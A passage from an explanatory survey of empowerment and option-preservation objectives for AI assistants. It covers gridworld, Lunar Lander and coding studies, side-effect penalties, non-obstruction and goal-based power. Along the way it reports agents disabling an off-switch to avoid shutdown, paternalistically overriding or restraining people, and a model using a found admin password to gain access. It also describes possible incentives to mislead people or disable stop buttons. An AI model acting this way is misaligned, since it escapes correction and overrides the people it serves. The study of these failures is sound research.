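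They also observe that if one agent fully controls a shared variable, the other has no control over it. They therefore prefer transfer empowerment to run from human to robot, because the reverse would encourage the robot to take control away from the human. The manager who runs Ana's town is in that position with the roads.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for Assistance via Empowerment, turned the idea into something they could test with people. They add the person's empowerment to whatever else the assistant is rewarded for:

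$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

The first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient c_emp sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In the motivating example, a hallway is full of heavy objects, and a robot could either carry the person through or clear a path and let her walk. Clearing the path leaves her in control, and it works wherever she is going.

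The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from her actions and helps her reach it. Du and colleagues compared the two in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square but is surrounded by blocks she can't move. The assistant can push the blocks and sees everything except the goal. Each condition had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table shows success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

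| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

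When goal inference failed, the assistant had pushed a block onto the person's true goal. She then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence about what she wanted, so neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this because it never acted on a guess about her goal, but that also made it slower. In the centre, it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. So empowerment is worth using only when the assistant is likely to be wrong about what the person wants.

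The study with real people used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, which shared the controls but couldn't see the site. One copilot's reward included an empowerment bonus. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% of the time with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher for leaving them in control, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

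True empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the bonus used a proxy. The copilot simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. The result is therefore good evidence that this kind of bonus helps novices with an unstable machine, but weaker evidence about empowerment itself. Players' comments suggest that they gained stability and lost some sideways control.

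When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large by setting c_emp too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing, even though the player wanted to land. It hovered because a lander can reach more places from the air than from the ground. This is an unusual kind of paternalism, since the copilot overruled the player only to keep her options open, not to steer her toward a particular place.

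### Learning the measure from behaviour

Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in larger environments, so they trained networks to distinguish the real future of a situation from futures drawn from other situations. One network receives the person's current action as an input, and another works without it. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action changed the odds of that future, and the average difference is the effective empowerment. The assistant receives this estimate as its reward.

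On Du and colleagues' gridworld with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the old one but ended up about as good. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The new method was also tested in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen, pairs scored about 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred rewards and 5 with the older empowerment method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant learned to follow its partner's lead. It waited until the partner had put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. These scores show that the estimate scales, but because no real people took part, they don't show that anyone would feel more in charge.

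The paper also contains the first formal link between empowerment and getting what one wants. Under its assumptions, with a long enough horizon,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J},$$

where 𝒥 is the person's average reward and β measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. The crux is the word "average". The theorem assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the world and averages over all of them. It protects someone whose goal is drawn at random. Ana has particular goals, and an assistant could raise the average while making those harder to reach.

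Myers and colleagues acknowledge something close to this. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody would want an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason. Myers and colleagues also assume there is only one person to empower. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping a user in this way can disempower a bystander.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to channel capacity itself, which they say lacks a clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured the gap between empowerment and the ability to reach goals in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every possible outcome was somebody's potential goal, which favours empowerment. For each state, they computed how much the outcome would reveal about the goal a person was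 pursuing. The state with the highest empowerment also scored highest on this measure in only 58% of the environments, though it was usually close. They also prove that in less favourable environments, a state can have the highest empowerment even when no goals can be reached from it.

### Language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapted the learned estimate to text. It measures the influence of AI agents themselves, so a manager's growing power could be measured in the same units as Ana's. Because the same situation can be worded in many ways, the paper's method, EELMA, first converts descriptions into numerical summaries that are similar when the meanings are similar. In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be computed, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94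 with those values.

Removing a model's instruction to reason step by step cut its effective empowerment in the gridworld from 0.19 bits to 0.01. As Song and colleagues made the puzzles larger, the models also used a smaller share of their channel capacity. All the moves were still legal, but the agents could no longer combine them into useful sequences. A person in a town too complicated for her to understand would likewise have high maximum empowerment but low effective empowerment.

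They also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access to more of a system. In a simulated online shop, the agent had to find an administrator's password on a hidden page and log in with it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones (true mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate of it can). The score was therefore higher when the agent gained much more access, although nobody had specified in the software that passwords were important. The measure was less reliable elsewhere, because weak models that made varied, useless errors could also score highly.

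*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and others, 2025) describes a way to train programming assistants, which suggest code as someone types, to empower the people using them. The method, Empower, relies on an inequality: the effective empowerment of the next piece of text a person writes can't exceed the uncertainty about what that piece will be. Predictable text therefore gives its writer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it. In training, the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above 2^(−η). This threshold was about 80% in the simulations (η = 0.32) and about 6% in the study with people (η = 4).

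Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion, without knowing which was which. Of the eighteen, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant (p = 0.015). The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. In simulations with another language model as the programmer, the method raised the rate of solved problems by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of code.

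The empowerment assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with the other's 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. Programmers may have liked it simply because it interrupted them less. Ellis and colleagues did not measure how much influence the programmers had, and the inequality gives only an upper limit on it.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that an assistant could notice when a person is about to take a predictable action and take it for her. This is harmless for closing brackets in code, but it creates a further difficulty outside programming. Suppose Ana has signed up for plan 3 every January for ten years because it matters to her more than anything else. Her choice is as predictable as a closing bracket, so an assistant that followed this suggestion would fill in the form for her.

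## Option preservation: keeping outcomes and goals within reach

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes Ana can reliably reach, not on which ones. If the manager replaces plan 3 with a ninth plan, Ana still has 3 bits of empowerment, even if plan 3 was the one she wanted. Her option set consists of the specific outcomes she could bring about from her current position, and option preservation aims to keep those outcomes, or the goals they serve, within her reach. Economists studied the value of such sets long before AI researchers did, and gave several reasons why an option that nobody uses might be worth something.

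### What an unused option is worth

One reason to keep options open is that people learn. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that development in their model is irreversible, and that information about its consequences arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of this information strengthens the case for postponing development by giving waiting an extra value, called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

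Plan 8 is the one that Ana could never undo. Suppose it will either bring her 10 units of benefit a year or cost her 6, with equal odds, while any other plan brings her 1. She will find out which within a year, and she is looking two years ahead. If she commits to plan 8 now, she can expect 2 units a year, or 4 in total. If she waits a year but ignores what she will learn, she can expect 1 + 2 = 3, so committing looks better. But if she waits and then decides with the information in hand, she can expect

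$$1 + \left(\tfrac12\cdot 10 + \tfrac12\cdot 1\right) = 6.5.$$

The quasi-option value of waiting is 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. Waiting has this value even if Ana isn't cautious by temperament, because the calculation uses only averages, but the other conditions must hold. If she could undo plan 8, she should try it at once and drop it if it went badly. That strategy is worth 7.5. If she could find out only by trying the plan, she would learn nothing by waiting a year.

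Ana may also be unsure of her own future tastes. The economist David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. She may prefer x to y today and still want both on the menu, because her preferences could reverse before she has to choose. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a later proposal of Arrow's that gives each possible preference a probability. In symbols, the value of a menu A is

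$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x\in A} u_i(x),$$

where p_i is the probability that Ana will turn out to have preferences i, and u_i(x) is what x would then be worth to her. Say she is 80% sure that she will want plan 1, which would be worth 10 to her against 4 for plan 5, and that otherwise the values are the other way round. A menu with plan 1 alone is worth 8.8, and a menu with both is worth 10. Plan 5 adds 1.2 although she will probably never take it. A plan that would not be her favourite under any preferences she might develop adds nothing.

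### Counting options, and Sen's objection

In both of these arguments, options matter because of what they might later bring. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, instead asked how to rank menus by freedom of choice alone. They proposed three axioms, which Foster restates in roughly this form:

1. Any two menus with one option each offer equal freedom.
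2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If two menus both lack some option, adding it to both leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does taking it away again.

Each sounds harmless. But if the ranking is also transitive (when A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B as much as C, A offers at least as much as C), then only one ranking satisfies all three:

$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \ge |B|.$$

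Here |A| is the number of options in A, so more freedom just means more options. For example, the menus {1, 2} and {3, 4} tie, whatever the four plans are. Menus {1} and {3} tie by the first axiom, and adding plan 2 to both makes {1, 2} tie with {3, 2}. Menus {2} and {4} also tie, and adding plan 3 to both makes {3, 2} tie with {3, 4}. The same steps work for larger menus of equal size, and the second and third axioms rank a larger menu above a smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting principle "naive".

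Foster traces the result to the first axiom by weakening the other two. He allows an extra option to leave freedom unchanged, and he drops the requirement about taking options away. The only rankings left still depend on the number of options, up to some ceiling, and not on their quality.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the quality of options has to matter. A town that offers only the plan Ana loves gives her, by the first axiom, as much freedom as a town that offers only the plan she dreads. Sen's theory is about capabilities, which Foster describes as people's real freedom to be and do what they "value and have reason to value". Counting options can't capture this, because seven plans that Ana would never consider count for as much as seven she might consider.

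Judging menus by quality can fail to protect options, though. Economists usually judge a menu by the item the person most prefers. If plan 1 really is Ana's favourite, the manager can then delete the other seven plans without lowering the menu's value. Sen suggested using preferences to supplement the freedom ranking, but *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that this gives a transitive ranking only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking wherever it applies.

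Foster's third approach, effective freedom, is more promising for Ana. It uses a list of preferences she might turn out to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best item is at least as good as the other's under every preference on the list. If the list contains a single preference, this is the same as the usual method, and the manager may delete the seven plans. If it contains every logically possible preference, any plan might be her favourite, so deleting even one reduces her freedom. The protection depends on how long the list is, and a manager that is sure it knows Ana's preferences will favour a short one.

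All of these rankings assume that the person chooses freely from the menu. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher because her village pressed her to follow a local chieftain's wishes. Her menu may still have been as large as anyone's. Foster treats this pressure as belonging to a separate aspect of freedom, the process aspect, which no ranking of menus can capture.

### Penalties for closing off outcomes

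AI researchers reached the same subject while trying to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may walk through a vase if the vase is in the way, and nobody can list every such object in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward. They first define the reachability of state y from state x as

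$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and γ_r is a discount. If γ_r is 1, R is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever get there. The penalty compares the present state x with a baseline state b, and is the average loss of reachability over all n states y:

$$\text{Loss}(x,b) = \frac1n\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

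Suppose a room holds three vases, and the agent can break them but not mend them. At first it can reach all 8 combinations of broken and intact vases. Once it breaks one, it can no longer reach the 4 combinations in which that vase is intact, so with γ_r = 1 the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, the penalty is 7/8. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the others.

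The formula leaves out gains, so a new outcome can't make up for a lost one. In Ana's case, it would count the loss of plan 3 even if the manager added a ninth plan. Krakovna and colleagues draw the same contrast with empowerment, which may stay the same when an agent swaps one reachable state for another.

In one gridworld used to test several baselines, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who will eat it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, the states that contain it would be permanently unreachable. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would be destroyed if it stayed on the belt.

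| Baseline | What the present state is compared with | Behaviour with relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Took the sushi away from the diner |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | In most versions, rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe |

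The sushi result is a small example of paternalism. The agent stopped a person from eating, even though it had no goal concerning their diet, because eating is irreversible and the penalty didn't distinguish the agent's own effects from those of other people's choices. The inaction baselines remove this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

They do not work everywhere. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road that will crash if it does nothing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. They also observe that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. These weights would answer Sen's objection, as long as they are Ana's own and not the manager's.

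### From outcomes to goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal from the present state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

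$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

Q is the attainable utility for goal R_i if the agent takes action a now and then pursues R_i as well as it can. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale is the total attainable utility after doing nothing.

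The auxiliary goals can be random. In a gridworld where the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner, five randomly generated goals, none specifically about crates, were enough to make the agent take the longer route. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that stays able to do many arbitrary things usually also stays able to do what people actually wanted. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a similar result on four tasks in SafeLife, a much more complicated set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. A single random goal was enough for the agent to finish its task while avoiding many side effects.

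AUP also penalises gains, which relative reachability ignores. In one of the 2019 tests, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off-switch. Disabling the switch removed none of the agent's options, so neither relative reachability nor a version of AUP that penalised only losses stopped it from doing so. Under full AUP, the agent left the switch alone because staying on would have greatly increased its ability to pursue almost any goal, and AUP penalises that increase.

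This matters for the manager that wants to buy up the roads. Suppose it could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and 15 on each if it has the roads. The penalty of 10 is divided by a scale of 20 and multiplied by λ, which was 0.67 by default in those tests, so the purchase reduces the manager's reward by about 0.34. A penalty on losses alone would not reduce it at all. But penalising gains also discourages an agent from making useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

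### Whose reach the penalties protect

Relative reachability and AUP both protect the agent's own ability to reach outcomes or goals. Each formula takes the maximum over policies the agent could follow, and neither includes Ana's abilities.

The manager's penalty sometimes protects Ana anyway. If the manager demolishes a bridge that neither of them could rebuild, both lose whatever lay beyond it, so the penalty reflects her loss. The penalty also protects people who can give the agent orders. Turner and colleagues had in mind designers who notice a mistake and correct the agent's goal. If the agent can still do many things, it can still do what those designers want. Ana doesn't set the manager's goals, so its abilities help her only if it uses them on her behalf.

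The penalties don't protect Ana when the manager can do something she can't. Suppose it locks the gate on the road that plan 4 needs and keeps the key. It can unlock the gate at any time, so it incurs no penalty under relative reachability with no discount. With a discount of 0.99 and one extra step to unlock the gate, the loss is at most 0.01 for each state behind it, even though Ana has lost plan 4 completely. The more capable the manager is, the worse its own reach is as a measure of hers, because fewer of the things that stop her would stop it.

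People's reactions to an agent's actions cause a further problem. If the penalty covers all of these reactions, the agent has a reason to control what people do, but if it covers none of them, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. Alex Turner, lead author on both AUP papers, came to suspect that nobody can avoid this trade-off without making value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

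### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a test that concerns the person's reach instead. He wanted to explain why people want corrigible AI systems, meaning ones that let humans correct them and don't manipulate those humans. His answer was that people want an AI that won't get in their way, whatever they turn out to want. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{AI}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{AI}) \quad\text{for every } P\in S.$$

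Here pol(P) is what the person would do if P were her goal, given her actual skill and knowledge. V is how well P would turn out as a result, given the AI's policy π_AI, over a reasonable period such as a year. So for every goal in the set, she must do at least as well with the AI on as with it off.

Ana might want to open a bakery or to cross the hills on foot in winter. Without the manager, her best efforts would succeed 30% of the time for the bakery and 90% for the crossing. The manager lends her money and finds her suppliers, but it also closes the hill road on days it considers dangerous.

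| Ana's goal | Manager off | Manager on | Non-obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a bakery | 30% | 95% | met |
| Cross the hills in winter | 90% | 60% | violated |

Her average chance of success rises from 60% to 77.5%, so a manager that maximised the average would go ahead. Non-obstruction doesn't let a gain on one goal offset a loss on another. It has the same structure as Foster's effective freedom, with the set S in place of the list of possible preferences. It also has the same weakness, because if the manager is allowed to leave the hills out of S when it is sure that Ana wants a bakery, it satisfies non-obstruction.

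With a broad set of goals, the test correctly rules out both benevolent dictatorship and manipulation. Turner counts a dictator AI that perfectly shares humanity's initial values as obstructing most goals, because people who wanted anything else would be stuck with it. In his example of manipulation, someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with blue ones, whatever she wanted at the start. Similarly, if Ana would end up on plan 1 whichever plan she first wanted, the manager has obstructed most of her possible goals, even if it used only true statements and left all eight plans open.

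The test includes no condition on authority. An AI that nobody can correct may pass if it leaves everyone more able to pursue their goals, and Turner accepts this. The town could therefore satisfy the inequality for every goal in S while having a ruler whom Ana can neither question nor remove, like Berlin's liberal-minded despot, provided that S doesn't include having a say in who rules her.

### When the default favours one goal

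A critic soon objected that, even without the AI, people may have much better prospects for some goals than for others. They could put great effort into the wrong target and accidentally serve one narrow goal extremely well. The critic's example is a world perfected for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Non-obstruction would then require the AI to do at least as well for those enthusiasts, even if almost everyone would later regret it. The AI might even have to lock in that outcome before anyone noticed the mistake.

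The same requirement can prevent the manager from being honest with Ana. Suppose she can't yet tell whether she cares more about staying near her family or about a career in medicine, so she would act the same way for either goal. Her current plan scores 100 for family and 40 for medicine. The manager knows of another plan that scores 99 for family and 90 for medicine. If it tells her, she will sensibly switch, and her result for the family goal will fall by one point, so a strictly non-obstructive manager must not tell her.

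The critic considered a different baseline, namely what people could do without the AI if they knew everything it knows. This would remove the reward for secrecy, but the critic came to doubt it because real people would fall far short of that standard. If the AI assumes that Ana will always act perfectly, it can leave her in a position where acting perfectly goes well but any mistake is a disaster.

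Turner disagreed that the default is so uneven. The comparison supposes, for each goal separately, that people have that goal and try hard to achieve it, rather than scoring a single future for every goal. He expected people to do reasonably well at most goals. But he agreed that non-obstruction would preserve any accidental advantage and that an AI should aim higher, for instance by empowering people broadly. He also said he had never meant non-obstruction as a rule for an AI to follow, since working out how people would fare under every goal is far too hard. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon. This answers the objection for someone trying to understand what corrigibility is for, but a town that wanted to bind its manager would still need a rule.

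The two agreed that the problem was real and that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. The AI would have to preserve, say, 98% of what people could achieve without it on each goal. The manager could then tell Ana about the better course, since 99% is above the 98% threshold, but it still couldn't close the hill road so often, because her chance of crossing would have to stay above 88%. A margin is safe only if the baseline stays fixed, because thirty-five changes that each preserve 98% of what the last one left would cut her prospects in half.

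## Power adjusted for human limits and shared among many people

Non-obstruction checks Ana's prospects separately for each goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) combines a person's prospects across goals into a single measure, a form of goal-based power. It counts, in bits, the goals she can reach, giving more weight to those she is more likely to achieve. Heitzig and Potham propose this measure as the objective of an AI system, which would try to increase people's power without guessing what they want.

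### Goals as events

In this approach a goal is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as Ana having a bakery by December. Formally, the event is a set of states of the world. Ana's score for a goal is the probability that the event happens if she tries for it. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, so nobody can claim more of the manager's help by wanting things more intensely than other people.

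The power of person h in state s is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where V is the probability of success and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. With eight reliable plans and one goal for each outcome, Ana has 3 bits, the same as her empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more. Suppose Ana can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. She can reach any of the four outcomes, but only with probability one half. Her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if she could choose between two certain outcomes, because the result always shows which coin she tossed. With ζ = 2, her goal-based power is log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits, compared with 1 bit for two certain outcomes.

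Similarly, two plans that each misfire 10% of the time give Ana 0.53 bits of empowerment if a misfire produces the other plan's outcome, and 0.9 bits if it produces a refund. Her goal-based power is about 0.70 bits in both cases, because she is equally likely to get what she wants.

Heitzig and Potham prove a link between the two measures for a single choice made by a person who never errs, with one goal for each outcome. If ζ = 1, goal-based power is at least as large as empowerment. For larger ζ, it is at least as large as

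$$\max_{\pi}\big(I(A;S) - (\zeta-1)\,H(S\mid A)\big),$$

which is empowerment with a penalty for any uncertainty that remains about the outcome once her action is known. Neither result holds for a fallible person, because mistakes lower goal-based power and leave empowerment unchanged.

In the 2025 paper the formula was partly a matter of choice. Its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proves that it is the only form that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom requires that power from two unrelated parts of life add up, and another that delaying everything equally not change which situation ranks higher. The axioms require only that ζ exceed 1. The argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. If the town draws Ana's outcome by lot, she has −3 bits, while eight reliable plans would give her +3 bits.

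The measure can therefore favor paternalism. If the manager abolishes the lot and imposes plan 1, Ana's power rises from −3 bits to 0 because her life becomes more predictable, even though she had no say before and has none now.

### A person who makes mistakes

The success probabilities are calculated for a fallible Ana, who sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise she deliberates and chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is her own estimate of the action's chance of achieving her goal. When β (beta) is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest Q.

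Heitzig and Potham first work out what Ana would do given her beliefs, and then how often it would actually succeed. If the road for plan 5 is open but she thinks it is closed, she probably won't try the plan, so it adds little to her power. The manager can raise her power just by telling her the road is open.

They also assume that Ana expects the worst of the manager wherever it has not publicly committed itself. They don't claim this is realistic, but it gives the manager a reason to make binding promises. Suppose the manager can do one of two jobs for Ana, and she has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, she has to guess, so each goal succeeds half the time and her power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If the manager ignores the buttons and does one of the jobs, her power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, and she always presses the right one, her power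 is 1 bit.

But labelled buttons help only if Ana uses them well. If she presses the right one with probability p, her power is log₂(2p²), which is above zero only if p exceeds about 71%. Below that, the manager scores higher by picking a job itself. Heitzig and Potham put this more mildly, saying that the robot will make the commitment if it thinks the person is sufficiently rational.

### How many options are best

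A manager that maximised empowerment would offer Ana as many distinct options as it could. Under goal-based power, adding options eventually does harm because it gives her more ways to choose wrongly.

Suppose the manager offers k options, each of which is certain to achieve a different goal. The right option has a Q of 1 and the others have a Q of 0, so Ana picks the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Putting this into the formula for power gives

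$$W(k) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

The first term rises with k and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance that Ana picks the one she wants | Goal-based power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits | 3.00 bits |
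| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

This fits the common experience of being overwhelmed by choice, but the "best" menu is strange because Ana would get the wrong thing almost half the time, whereas with only eight options she would get the right one three times out of four. The success rate at the best menu size is roughly 1 − 1/ζ, so a higher success rate there requires a larger ζ.

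The result also depends heavily on β, which the manager estimates. If the manager estimates Ana's β at 1, the best menu has two options, and cutting her eight plans to two raises her measured power from −0.68 bits to 0.10. If it estimates β below about 0.88, the best menu has only one option. A manager using goal-based power can therefore justify taking plans away from Ana by rating her judgement as poor, whereas a boundary as Critch defines it is no weaker for someone with poor judgement. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might adopt convenient but wrong beliefs about human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to break their approach.

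But removing options is rarely the only remedy. If the manager sorts a hundred plans into ten groups of ten, and Ana picks a group and then a plan, she has about 3.4 bits by the same formulas instead of 1.5, even if she knows she may slip again at the second step. In Heitzig and Potham's model, β can also vary with the situation, so the manager can gain by letting her make the choice when she is rested.

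Another remedy is for the robot to ask Ana to confirm her choice. If she errs 10% of the time and counts each step of delay as a 1% loss, the robot in the 2025 paper asks twice before it obeys. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also counts the delay in the final, successful round, so its robot asks once. The robot eventually obeys because Ana could never achieve the goal if it didn't. A robot with this objective may also have less welcome incentives to mislead people about one another, withhold dangerous means, or disable a stop button.

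Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld where a simulated person can't open the locked door between her and her goal. The robot doesn't know her goal, so it treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the doorway so she could get through. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have similar reasons to open the door, so the test shows that a robot can learn to pursue this measure, but not that the measure is better than empowerment. The test also involved only one person.

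### Helping one person at another's expense

With a second person present, an assistant that empowers only its user can do harm without meaning to. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, a paper they later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in gridworlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They say that the assistant disempowers the bystander if

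$$J_B(\pi_A) < J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where J_B is the bystander's expected empowerment over time, π_A is the assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The reference assistant is the baseline.

In one grid, boxes trapped the user in a corner, and the bystander needed a narrow hallway to get out. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box aside, but left it blocking the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective didn't reward doing so. The user and the bystander had no conflict of interest, since each earned a separate reward and both could stand on the same goal square.

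To see how common this was, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts in which the user started out trapped and the bystander's goal was within reach. The share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander ranged from 27% to 96%, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trying to achieve.

Both extremes come from a setting in which the assistant could also freeze the bystander in place. There, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts, compared with 96% for one that tried to infer the user's goal. Both objectives omit the bystander, which seems to explain the harm better than anything peculiar to empowerment.

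Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which the harm must occur. Suppose certain actions raise the user's empowerment and each costs the bystander at least δ. If the assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, by a total of η, and everything else it does differently helps the bystander by at most ε, then the bystander loses at least

$$\eta\,\delta - \varepsilon.$$

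Blocking the only hallway is an action of this kind. The theorem doesn't show how often real assistants will face such situations, and in an open field they might never face one.

The obvious fix is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, with the same walls but different positions for the goals and the keys that people had to collect first. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell significantly. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant which accepts this loss for its user may be better aligned with wider social values, although the user may disagree. They also doubt that the method would work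 with many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

### Protecting the last choice

A manager that maximizes a plain sum of bits can still sacrifice one person for another. Say Ana and Ben can each choose between two plans, so each has 1 bit. If the manager takes away Ana's choice and gives Ben five plans, the total rises from 2 bits to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

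Heitzig and Potham use a sum that counts losses by the weak more heavily:

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

The exponent η, unrelated to the η in Yang and colleagues' theorem, is slightly above 1 and evens out power over time. It doesn't affect the ranking of two situations at a single moment. The other exponent, ξ (xi), sets the aversion to inequality, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 1. Each person then adds 2^(−W) to the sum, which can be thought of as her shortfall, and the manager tries to make the total small. A person with n reliable options has a shortfall of 1/n, so it is 1 for someone with no choice, ½ for someone with two options and ⅛ for someone with eight.

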